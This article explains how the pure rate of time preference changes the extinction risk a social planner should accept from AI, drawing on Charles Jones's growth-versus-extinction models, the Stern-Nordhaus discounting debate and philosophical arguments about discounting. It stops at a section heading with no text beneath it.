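# How the Pure Rate of Time Preference Changes the Optimal Speed of AI Adoption

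## The growth-versus-extinction model and its discount rate

Economists who study advanced artificial intelligence often treat its adoption as a gamble that could make economies grow much faster and perhaps lengthen lives, but could also kill everyone. A planner deciding whether to adopt AI, wait, or refuse it must weigh the gains against the chance of extinction. The gains and the losses from extinction would both extend far into the future, so the answer depends partly on the pure rate of time preference, written ρ (rho), which is the yearly rate at which the planner discounts wellbeing only because it comes later.

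The Stanford economist Charles Jones developed the best-known version of this gamble. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for AI-driven growth. Whether an impatient planner would adopt AI faster than a patient one depends on when the gains and losses occur and on what the discount rate includes.

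### Pure time preference and what it leaves out

The usual way to score a possible future is to add up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each year, multiply each year's total by a weight, and sum the results. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of the debate, writes the score as

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

Here N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is their average consumption, u(c) is the wellbeing (utility) that one person gets from consuming c, and Δ(t) is the weight. With a constant pure rate of time preference ρ, the weight is e^(−ρt). If ρ is zero, every year counts the same. The formula ignores inequality within a generation, since it gives everyone alive at a given time the same consumption.

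People often say "the discount rate" and mean something broader than ρ. The largest addition comes from growth. A dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so if people expect to be richer later, a later dollar is worth less even to someone with no impatience at all. The Ramsey rule puts the two together:

interest rate = ρ + γg

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and γ (gamma) is the curvature of utility, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With γ = 2, a doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. Suppose ρ is 1 percent, γ is 2 and consumption grows at 2 percent a year. The planner then asks a return of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent on savings, and four of those five points come from growth. An economist can also run the rule backwards, from an observed interest rate to ρ, but has to settle on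 γ first. The same 5 percent return implies ρ = 1 percent if γ is 2, and ρ = 3 percent if γ is 1. Choosing ρ so that a model reproduces observed interest rates and saving is market-based discounting.

The Ramsey rule applies to small projects, which leave the growth path roughly unchanged, but adopting AI could change the whole path. A growth-versus-extinction model therefore adds up total utility along each path and discounts it only at ρ, with an adjustment for population. The curvature of u already accounts for the falling value of extra consumption, so using a 5 percent market return in place of ρ would count growth twice.

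Population growth counteracts impatience because later years hold more people. If the population grows at rate n, the planner discounts wellbeing per person at ρ − n, which is the effective discount rate, r. Jones splits population growth into a birth rate b and a death rate m, which gives r = ρ − b + m. In his main calculations he sets ρ − b at 1 percent and m at 1 percent, so r is 2 percent, and he never needs a separate figure for ρ. Different values of ρ can therefore produce the same r. For example, r is 2 percent if ρ is 2 percent and the population is constant, or if ρ is 3 percent and the population grows at 1 percent.

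Greaves points out that anyone who uses the population-weighted formula to compare futures with different numbers of people has accepted total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, however many people share it. Climate economists can mostly avoid this commitment by taking population as given, but economists modeling extinction can't, because extinction changes the population.

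A planner may also discount the future because humanity might not survive to see it. The background risk is the yearly chance of extinction from causes present even without AI. If it is 0.5 percent a year, the probability that anyone is alive in year t is e^(−0.005t), and a planner with ρ = 0 weights the future exactly as a planner with ρ = 0.5 percent would in a world with no extinction risk. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a commentary on Jones's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the discount rate in his simplest model can be read this way. Background risk and pure time preference are no longer interchangeable once AI can raise or lower the risk, because no technology changes how much a planner ought to care about the year 2500.

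### What different rates do to the future

The weight e^(−ρt) falls slowly or very fast depending on ρ, and differences that look small on a yearly basis become enormous over centuries.

| ρ per year | Weight after 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22% | 5% | about 1 part in 3.3 million |
| 1.5% | 47% | 22% | about 1 part in 1,800 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

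The same arithmetic applies to money. The United Nations climate panel's *Fourth Assessment Report* (IPCC, 2007) puts the present value of $1 million due in 100 years at about $52,000 with a 3 percent discount rate. This matches the 5 percent in the table, apart from a small difference because the report compounds yearly and the table compounds continuously.

If wellbeing stays constant forever, the weight at year 100 is also the share of all discounted wellbeing that lies more than a century away. That share is 5 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent and 90 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. The whole future is worth 1/ρ years of present wellbeing, which is about 33 years at 3 percent, 67 at 1.5 percent and 1,000 at 0.1 percent. Extinction therefore destroys thirty times as much value for a planner who discounts at 0.1 percent as for one who discounts at 3 percent.

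The rates of 0.1 and 1.5 percent are reference points from climate economics. The lower one comes from the *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Greaves lists its values as 0.1 percent for ρ, 1 for γ and 1.3 percent for growth, which give a discount rate of 1.4 percent under the Ramsey rule. Britain's standard rate for public projects included 0.5 percent for pure time preference. According to UK government guidance, Stern dropped this component because he thought it indefensible where a decision moves large amounts of wealth, irreversibly, from the future to the present. He kept an allowance for the chance that humanity does not survive, so his 0.1 percent is strictly a background risk (close to 10 percent over a century) and his pure time preference is zero. Near-zero discounting means setting ρ at or close to zero on the ground that wellbeing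 counts equally whenever it occurs.

The 1.5 percent comes from William Nordhaus, whose DICE model is a standard tool for weighing the costs and benefits of climate policy. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) lowered ρ from 1.5 to 1.0 percent and raised γ from 1.45 to 1.5 because market interest rates had fallen. The revision reduced the model's average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 from 4.2 to 3.9 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus follow the market-based approach to discounting. They fit ρ and γ together to observed returns and say they are making no moral judgment on how the market divides income between generations. According to Greaves, the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over how much to spend on climate change stems almost entirely from the discount rate.

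### The planner's choice

Write W₀ for discounted wellbeing in a world without AI and W_AI for discounted wellbeing in a world where AI has arrived and everyone has survived. Adoption carries a one-time probability δ (delta) that everyone dies. The planner adopts if

(1 − δ) · W_AI > W₀

The largest risk that the planner will accept is the δ that makes the two sides equal:

δ* = 1 − W₀ / W_AI

If success would make the future 25 percent more valuable, δ* is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20 percent. If success would make it 5 percent more valuable, δ* is just under 5 percent.

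The left-hand side has no term for the case in which everyone dies, because Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Any other number would do as a starting point. But a ratio such as W₀/W_AI needs a zero, and with death at zero the utility of a life has to be positive for living to be better than dying. The usual formula for utility does not guarantee this. Economists like it because γ stays the same at every level of consumption, but when γ is above 1 its central term, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), is always negative. Jones therefore adds a constant ū:

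u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ equals 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and utility rises without limit as consumption grows, though ever more slowly. When γ is above 1, the negative term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it.

To find ū one needs to know how good life is now compared with what money can add to it. Jones uses the value of a life-year, v, measured in years of average consumption:

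v = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

where u′(c) is the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption brings. American estimates of what people will pay to reduce small risks of death come to about $10 million per life saved for a 40-year-old with some 40 years left, or about $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000. Dividing gives v ≈ 6.

With today's consumption set to 1, utility today is 6 for every value of γ. When γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, ū, of 7. Doubling everyone's consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and no amount of wealth can add more than a sixth to the value of being alive. When γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5. A planner with either value of γ is therefore risking nearly everything people have for a fairly small improvement. Log utility has no ceiling, and a 55-fold rise in consumption takes utility from 6 to 10.

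The calibration implies that utility falls to zero at one seventh of American consumption, about $5,700 a year, when γ = 2, and at about $11,000 when γ = 3. Taken literally, it rates the lives of a large share of the world's people as worse than death. This matters little when the planner compares futures at least as rich as present-day America, as it mostly does in Jones's paper, but the formula should not be used to value poor people's lives. Another weakness is that the figure of 6 comes from risks that individuals take with their own lives. Jones grants that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person faces the same odds either way, and that many people find extinction worse. If they are right, δ* should be lower.

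### Acceptable risk and optimal delay

The maximum acceptable risk, δ*, applies to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Real planners can also wait. In the simplest version of this option, the danger from AI falls by a fixed percentage for each year of waiting because safety research continues. *An Extension for EAs* adds this kind of pause to Jones's model. If the yearly risk from running AI starts at 1 percent and shrinks by about 10 percent a year, a five-year pause reduces it to about 0.6 percent, but society goes without AI-driven growth for those five years. The optimal delay is the number of years that best balances the lower risk against the lost growth.

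Proposals to regulate AI use much the same two quantities. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would cap the existential risk each leading company may run, for example at 1 percent a month, while limiting the total delay to about a year so that a rival does not catch up. In a scenario built on the group's own estimates, one policy cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of five years' worth of AI services. Gan reports both figures but does not convert one into the other. A growth-versus-extinction model makes that conversion, which depends on ρ because the services are lost in the next few years, while the losses from a catastrophe extend over all the years to come.

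### When the rate cancels

Jones begins with a model in which ρ makes no difference at all. Society chooses a number of years, T, for which to run an AI. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and brings a probability h of extinction. Jones then removes time from the problem. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and the survivors go on consuming the same amount forever. Expected welfare is

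e^(−hT) · (1/ρ) · N · u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption at the start and e^(−hT) is the probability of surviving.

Now consider running the AI for one more year. The cost is a probability h of losing N people's wellbeing forever, which comes to h · u(c) · N/ρ. The benefit is g more consumption for those N people, also forever, which comes to g · c · u′(c) · N/ρ. Both sides contain N/ρ. Divide it out, rearrange, and the planner should keep the AI running until

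v(c) = g/h

that is, until a year of life has become so valuable that further growth no longer justifies the risk. Neither ρ nor the size of the population is left in the rule.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, which some observers think AI could achieve, and h at 1 percent, which he admits is "completely made up". The ratio g/h is then 10, so the planner runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. With log utility, that takes 40 years and raises consumption 55-fold, at a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at an accumulated risk of 2 percent. Doubling h to 2 percent lowers g/h to 5, below today's v of 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The stopping time depends heavily on γ and h,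 but in each case it is the same for a planner who discounts at 3 percent as for one who discounts at 0.1 percent. The lower discount rate multiplies both the loss from extinction and the gain from permanently higher living standards by thirty.

The discount rate cancels out only if the gain from AI lasts exactly as long as the loss from extinction and is the same proportion of that loss every year. The table shows what happens otherwise, giving the maximum acceptable extinction risk, δ*, for a simple example. In the example, γ = 2 and the population is constant, so r equals ρ. AI doubles consumption, which raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and the extinction risk comes at the moment of adoption. Consumption stays flat apart from the changes listed in the table.

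| Effect of AI on consumption | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it at once, forever | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Doubles it at once, but it would have doubled after 50 years without AI | 6.0% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Doubles it forever, starting after 50 years | 1.8% | 3.8% | 7.3% |

If the economy would have caught up without AI, adopting AI improves fifty years but puts all later ones at risk. A patient planner sees little value in that trade, so δ* falls almost to zero. Patience makes the risk more attractive when the benefit comes late and then lasts. Both patterns appear in Jones's fuller model, where ordinary growth slowly closes the gap that AI opens, while a lasting fall in death rates adds more people every year.

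## The case from market-based discounting: accept a limited risk

People show how they weigh the present against the future when they borrow, save or invest. Economists who favor market-based discounting think public policy should follow those choices, which usually means a ρ of 1 to 3 percent a year. A planner with such a rate cares a great deal about the next few decades and very little about the year 2500. Extinction is still an enormous loss to this planner, but a finite one, so a large enough rise in living standards can justify some risk of it. In Jones's calculations, the acceptable risk is only a few percent once γ is 2 or more.

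### Why policy might follow the market

Part of the case is opportunity cost, since money that a government spends on a long-term project could have earned a return elsewhere. At 5 percent a year, $1 million grows to about $130 million in a century. A project that costs $1 million now and brings people $50 million of benefits in 100 years would leave them poorer than investing the money would. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, calls this the descriptive approach to discounting. Arrow was lecturing on climate policy and preferred to start from ethics, but he granted that the argument holds to the extent that a public project displaces private investment. Taxes also displace consumption, and the argument does not apply to money that would have been consumed.

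Opportunity cost is a weaker guide when the danger is extinction. A fund can compensate later generations for a warmer climate, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. The argument is therefore more useful for deciding how much a government should spend on AI safety than for deciding how much extinction risk it should accept.

Supporters also appeal to consistency. Governments discount when they decide on roads, power plants and safety rules, and Arrow reports that official American policy required a return of 10 percent on public investment from 1972 and 7 percent from 1992. Suppose an agency discounts deaths from air pollution at 3 percent a year and deaths from AI at zero. A death 50 years from now then counts about a fifth as much as a present one if pollution causes it, but fully if AI does. The agency could save more lives with the same money by treating the two alike. But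 officials could also do that by lowering the rate on pollution, and they don't always discount. Arrow gives the example of nuclear waste, where policymakers have asked for a very small chance of a leak within ten thousand years, even though a death several centuries away would hardly count at any ordinary discount rate.

The remaining argument is that if citizens prefer benefits sooner, a democratic government should not impose a patience they don't show in their own lives. Part of what they save is for their heirs, so they seem to discount their own descendants too. But later generations can't vote or trade in today's markets. Arrow concludes that very long-lived public investments are matters of moral obligation, and that market data don't directly reveal people's ethical judgments. He still arrives at a positive ρ because of the sacrifice a zero rate would require from the present generation.

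### How much would a planner with zero ρ save?

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the argument its basic form in the 1960s, and Arrow restates it with a simple case. The world lasts forever, but only the first generation can invest. Each unit of consumption it gives up gives every later generation a small benefit. If ρ is zero, each unit given up is a finite loss that produces an infinite total gain, however small the yearly benefit. The planner therefore wants the first generation to keep giving up consumption until it has almost nothing left.

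A one-time opportunity with endless returns is an artificial case, so Arrow turns to one in which every generation can invest. Each unit of capital produces α units of output a year, and people either consume the output or add it to the capital stock. The return on saving is α, so the Ramsey rule becomes α = ρ + γg, and consumption grows at g = (α − ρ)/γ. Capital has to grow at the same rate. Since capital grows at α times the share of output that people save, the best saving share is

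s = g/α = (1 − ρ/α)/γ

When ρ is zero, the saving rate s is 1/γ, no matter how productive capital is. The estimates of γ available to Arrow were 1.5 or less, which implies that people should save at least two-thirds of their income. He calls this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation." The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who first derived the result in 1928, thought discounting ethically indefensible but admitted that the saving rate was far above what anyone would normally suggest. Arrow's tentative answer is a ρ of about 1 percent.

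The saving share also depends heavily on γ, falling to a half when γ is 2 and to a third when γ is 3. A planner with a high γ doesn't want poor people today to make sacrifices for rich people tomorrow, so a high γ can provide much of the protection that people today need, even without any impatience. Arrow's 1 percent doesn't offer much protection in this model. If capital returns 5 percent and γ is 1.5, raising ρ from zero to 1 percent lowers the saving share from 67 percent to 53 percent.

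Productivity growth weakens the objection further. In Arrow's example all growth comes from saving, and extra capital never becomes less useful. In the textbook growth model, technology makes later generations richer whether or not anyone saves more, and each additional machine adds less than the one before. The best long-run saving share, for a constant population, is then

s = a(g + d)/(ρ + γg + d)

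where a is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, d is the rate at which capital wears out, and g now comes from technology. With a at one third, d at 5 percent, g at 2 percent and γ at 1.5, a planner with zero ρ saves 29 percent of output. A planner with ρ at 1 percent saves 26 percent. Plenty of countries already save that much, so in this model a zero rate asks for nothing extreme.

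In the textbook model, extra capital becomes less productive because there are too few workers to use it. If advanced AI could replace the workers, the economy would look more like Arrow's example, and a patient planner would again want a very high saving rate.

Even where the objection succeeds, it is mainly about sacrifice. In Arrow's solution, which builds on 1968 work by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, each generation recognizes a duty to treat all generations equally but does not feel bound to sacrifice itself completely to that duty. Society then saves as if it discounted the whole future, though each generation would like all later ones to be treated alike. This seems a good reason not to demand two-thirds of people's income, but it is a much weaker reason for exposing later generations to extinction, since refusing to make someone richer is different from putting their existence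 at risk.

### The risk that a market-based planner accepts

Jones's fuller model shows what a planner with a market-based rate would do. Without AI, consumption per person grows at 2 percent a year. With AI, it either grows at 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. All of the risk occurs at the moment of adoption. In this version, AI does not affect death rates, which Jones varies separately.

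To compare the two futures, set today's consumption and population to 1 and let consumption grow at a constant rate g. For γ above 1, adding up discounted utility gives

U(g) = ū/r − 1/(γ − 1) · 1/(r + (γ − 1)g)

The first term is the value of living at the utility ceiling forever. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, which faster growth closes sooner. The cutoff is again one minus the ratio of the two futures:

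δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

With Jones's baseline r of 2 percent and γ = 2, the first term is 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so that future is worth 325. With AI it is 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or 8.3, and the future is worth 341.7. The ratio of 325 to 341.7 gives a δ* of 4.9 percent. Jones reports these cutoffs:

| Curvature of utility (γ) | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings an immediate singularity |
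|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The figures come from the November 2023 working paper. Jones (2025) reports similar results in slides on the 2024 journal version, with a risk of 33 percent for log utility and a cutoff that "plummets" when γ is 2 or 3.

The top row is close to log utility, which has no upper bound. With exactly log utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1, which is also common in the economics literature.

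When γ is 2, utility today is 6 and infinite wealth would raise it to 7, so wealth can add at most one seventh of the final total. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would deliver half of that gain anyway, in discounted terms. The singularity adds the other half, one fourteenth of the total, which is the 7.1 percent in the singularity column.

According to notes from a lecture Jones gave at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, the singularity cutoff rises with the discount rate because a more impatient planner cares less that ordinary growth would eventually have made people rich anyway. But the effect is small within the market-based range. If the population is constant, so that r equals ρ, and growth with AI is 10 percent, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 3.5 percent at ρ = 1 percent and 5.5 percent at ρ = 3 percent when γ is 2. When γ is 3, the cutoffs are 1.2 and 2.3 percent. A discount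 rate close to zero would push the cutoffs towards zero.

Impatience alone can't justify accepting a large extinction risk. With γ = 2 and growth of 10 percent, no discount rate raises the highest acceptable risk above about 5.7 percent. Fast growth still takes years to make people much richer, and a very impatient planner places little value on those years. Even for an immediate singularity, the limit is one in seven. Market-based discounting therefore doesn't justify rapid adoption in general. With γ = 2, the planner in Jones's baseline rejects AI if the extinction risk exceeds roughly one in twenty.

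A planner who wants to follow the market also has to choose γ, and an interest rate doesn't settle that choice. With growth of 2 percent a year, several pairs of ρ and γ fit a market return of 5 percent, and they lead to very different cutoffs for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent (again with a constant population):

| γ | ρ that fits a 5% return | Maximum acceptable risk (δ*) |
|---|---|---|
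| 1 | 3% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |

Two economists could therefore agree on the market return and on the principle of following it, and still disagree eightfold about the acceptable risk.

Citizens also differ in how much AI risk they would accept. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. In Jones's simple model, AI use stops when this value, which is 6 for the average American, reaches 10. The richer person would therefore never start using AI, while the poorer one would continue well past the point where the average American would stop. In the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones says that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person and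 so may be more willing to gamble. A policy based on citizens' preferences would have to average over these differences, and the people building AI may not be representative.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A cutoff of one in twenty is no higher than the risk AI researchers typically estimate. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A planner with γ = 2 would hesitate to adopt AI at a 5 percent risk and refuse at 10 percent, unless someone could make AI safer first. Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and studies how much society should spend on making AI safer.

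Jones again values an American life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with Covid-19, which killed around 0.3 percent of those it infected. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back economic activity in response. His point is that people have made large sacrifices to avoid deaths before, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

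In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for one period, usually ten years. The risk of extinction comes at the end of the period, and the person survives with a probability that depends on the spending. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η · δ · V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the extinction risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Even with cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 percent for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so this rough calculation supports spending that share of GDP on safety.

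The full version lets the effectiveness of spending change with the amount. Jones starts from a risk of 1 percent and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. With γ = 2 and no weight on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The best share falls to 8.3 percent if the starting risk is 0.5 percent, to 5.9 percent if at most a fifth of the risk is avoidable, and to 10.2 percent if the danger is 20 years away.

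Jones has no firm estimates for several of these inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations using values drawn at random from wide ranges. In the baseline, the starting risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million.

| Simulations | Average share of GDP | Runs in which zero is best | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight on future generations | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
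| Some weight on future generations | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| No weight on future generations, starting risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

In the middle row, Jones counts only as many future people as are alive today. Spending nothing is best in the runs where the risk is very small or spending hardly reduces it. At a risk of 0.1 percent, with the other baseline values unchanged, the person would spend nothing. The effectiveness of safety spending is the least certain input, since Jones has no data on how much a given amount of money would reduce the risk. The figures above are from a March 2025 draft. In the published chapter, Jones keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.

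The discount rate has little effect on this result. Raising Jones's rate from about 1 percent a year to 3 percent, while keeping the value of a life at $10 million, lowers the baseline share only from 15.8 percent to about 13.6 percent. The danger is a decade away and the people at risk are already alive, so discounting has little time to shrink the benefit of protecting them. An economist who rejects any special concern for the far future can therefore still favor spending far more on AI safety.

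### Do advocates of speed rely on discounting?

In 2015 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. SIEPR quotes his next sentence: "But in the meantime, there will be great companies created with serious machine learning." Altman offered no argument about how to weigh the future, though the remark sounds like extreme discounting. He then announced that he had just funded research on AI safety.

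*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) gives a more developed defense of speed. Matthew Barnett wants faster AI because he expects it to bring medical progress and prosperity to billions of people now alive. He sets aside effects over billions of years because short-term effects are "the only consequences we can predict with any meaningful degree of reliability." In practice this resembles a high discount rate, since he leaves distant effects out of the calculation. But Barnett says that people who reject arguments from the very distant future are not merely impatient, and his case would hold even if ρ were zero. A one-year delay seems clearly worthwhile to him if it lowers the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that lowers it by one point does not.

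Jones does not recommend acceleration. He built his models to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, and SIEPR reports his warning that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. He is more definite about safety spending, telling Stanford's business school that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026). One percent of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because slowing down alone would not stop the others. He suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research, and placing international controls on advanced AI like those on nuclear weapons.

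## The case from near-zero discounting: refuse small risks and wait

A planner who doesn't discount future wellbeing has far more to lose from extinction than one who discounts at market rates, but only a little more to gain from getting rich early. In Jones's model with γ = 2, lowering the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent cuts the acceptable extinction risk from about 7 percent to less than 1 percent, even if AI would make everyone infinitely rich overnight. This result depends on the ethical claim that wellbeing matters equally whenever it occurs and the economic claim that people would keep getting richer without AI.

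### Why a date should not count

The ethical claim is much older than the debate about AI. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) asked how far people should consider posterity when its interests conflict with their own. He answered that, from a universal point of view, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness." His one exception was for uncertainty, because people know less about how their actions will affect later generations, or whether there will be any. Stern's 0.1 percent rests on the same exception.

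Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, blamed discounting on "the weakness of the imagination." Parfit (1981) argued against discounting all effects on people's welfare by a fixed percentage a year, writing that a mere difference in timing is "in itself morally neutral." At 5 percent, an effect next year counts more than a thousand times as much as the same effect in 200 years, though a broken leg will presumably hurt just as much then.

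Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that prominent critics of utilitarianism share Stern's position, which Nordhaus dismissed as a product of the British utilitarian tradition. John Rawls saw no grounds for pure time preference. Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time doesn't make them less deserving or their needs less pressing, so it isn't the kind of fact that can lower their moral status. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is about extinction risk, describes philosophers as nearly unanimous in rejecting pure time preference.

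To count the future lives that extinction prevents as a loss, a planner must think it better for happy people to exist than not to exist. Impartiality about dates doesn't imply this, because if everyone dies in 2040, nobody is alive in 2140 to suffer from it. Sidgwick held that if average happiness stays the same, utilitarians should want as many people as possible to enjoy it. The growth-versus-extinction model makes the same assumption because it uses total utilitarianism. Someone who rejects the assumption can agree that dates don't matter and still see extinction mainly as the deaths of people now alive.

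### Favoring one's own generation

The main moral defense of discounting is that people may care more about those close to them. Stern called it the only ethical argument for pure time preference with any force. Mogensen develops it as "discounting for kinship." He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status or that everyone should put her first. Caney's argument therefore doesn't cover this case, since people can give someone less weight without thinking that the person matters less. Parents may put their children first, then their grandchildren, and so on as ties weaken with each generation. When someone lives is only a rough measure of how distant the relationship is.

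Parfit raised two objections in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and repeated them with the economist Tyler Cowen in 1992. One is that special ties don't excuse inflicting grave harm. Mogensen replies that such ties do seem to affect when harm is permissible. Many people would turn a runaway trolley away from five strangers and towards one, but would have much stronger reasons not to if the one were their own child. He adds that large policies change who is born, so people living centuries from now may not be worse off than they would otherwise have been. Extinction is an extreme case. It kills the people alive at the time, but people who are never born suffer no harm, so a rule against inflicting harm does little to protect them.

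Parfit's other objection, which is more damaging to a constant discount rate, is that concern for descendants may fall from one generation to the next but can't fall by the same percentage forever, because people owe something even to strangers. At 2 percent a year, someone living 500 years from now counts about 1/22,000 as much as someone alive today. Hardly anyone thinks a stranger on another continent counts so little. A rate that falls over time would fit family ties better, but it makes generations disagree. Ramsey imagined a society that applies a higher rate to the next fifty years than to later ones. People in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the low rate, while people in 2000 would compare them at the high one and might undo the earlier generation's plan.

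The number of descendants also matters. Suppose concern for each descendant halves with each generation, as genetic relatedness does. If everyone has two children, a person will have four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, so each generation as a whole gets the same weight. Kinship justifies discounting whole generations only if concern for each descendant falls faster than the number of descendants grows.

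Most people are also unrelated to any particular family or country, whether they live now or in 2200. Mogensen accepts that this limits the argument for ordinary decisions. For decisions that affect everyone, such as climate policy, he suggests that present-day humanity could act as a group that is partial to its own descendants. A decision to risk extinction seems to qualify too. His argument therefore gives some support to discounting the next few generations, but it sets a minimum on how much later people count.

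### How the acceptable risk falls with the rate

Jones derives a formula for the most favorable case, an immediate singularity, with death rates unchanged. For γ above 1, the maximum acceptable risk is

δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r]

where g₀ is the growth rate of consumption per person without AI.

The term 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] is the most that money can still add to life, as a share of the best possible life. With γ = 2, it is one seventh when v = 6 and one thirteenth when v = 12. A higher v means life is already better compared with what money can add, so risking it for more money makes less sense.

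The term 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r] is the share of this gain that ordinary growth would not have delivered. With γ = 2 and growth of 2 percent a year, the gap between utility and its ceiling shrinks by 2 percent a year, halving in about 35 years. The term is 1/2 for a planner who discounts at 2 percent, who cares mostly about the decades before the gap closes. It is only 1/21 for a planner who discounts at 0.1 percent, because most of the wellbeing this planner cares about lies in centuries when people would be rich with or without AI.

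The table applies the formula with v = 6 and g₀ = 2 percent. For γ = 2, it also splits δ* into the gain from AI and the value of the future that the planner puts at risk, both in units of utility, with one year of life today worth 6 units.

| Effective discount rate (r) | Gain from a singularity, γ = 2 | Future at risk, γ = 2 | δ*, γ = 2 | δ*, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.7 | 175 | 9.5% | 3.8% |
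| 2% | 25 | 350 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 33.3 | 700 | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 1,400 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 47.6 | 7,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Limit as r falls to zero | 50 | no limit | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the pure rate of time preference from 2 percent to 0.1 percent makes the future 20 times as valuable but less than doubles the gain from AI. The loss from extinction has no upper limit, but the gain can never exceed 50, or a little over eight years of life at today's standard, because ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off.

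Jones reports a similar calculation with ρ − b at −0.45 percent, which is negative because the birth rate, b, exceeds the pure rate of time preference, ρ. With a death rate of 1 percent, r is 0.55 percent, and the acceptable risk is 3.1 percent for γ = 2 and 0.9 percent for γ = 3. He compares the result to the philosopher William MacAskill's argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for giving great weight to future generations.

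Patience has much less effect when utility is close to logarithmic. With γ = 1.01, greater patience lowers Jones's cutoff only from 93 percent to 91 percent, and at r = 0.1 percent the formula still gives 79 percent. Even very rich people would gain a lot from more consumption, so centuries of ordinary growth would be a poor substitute for a singularity. Near-zero discounting therefore leads to caution only if extra wealth eventually stops adding much to people's lives.

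The result depends just as much on growth continuing without AI, since a patient planner has more reason to accept the risk if the economy would otherwise stagnate. If g₀ is zero, the term that contains r equals 1, and a planner with γ = 2 accepts a risk of one in seven at any positive rate. At r = 0.1 percent, the cutoff is 1.3 percent if growth is 1 percent a year and 0.7 percent if growth is 2 percent.

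### Two planners and a 3 percent risk

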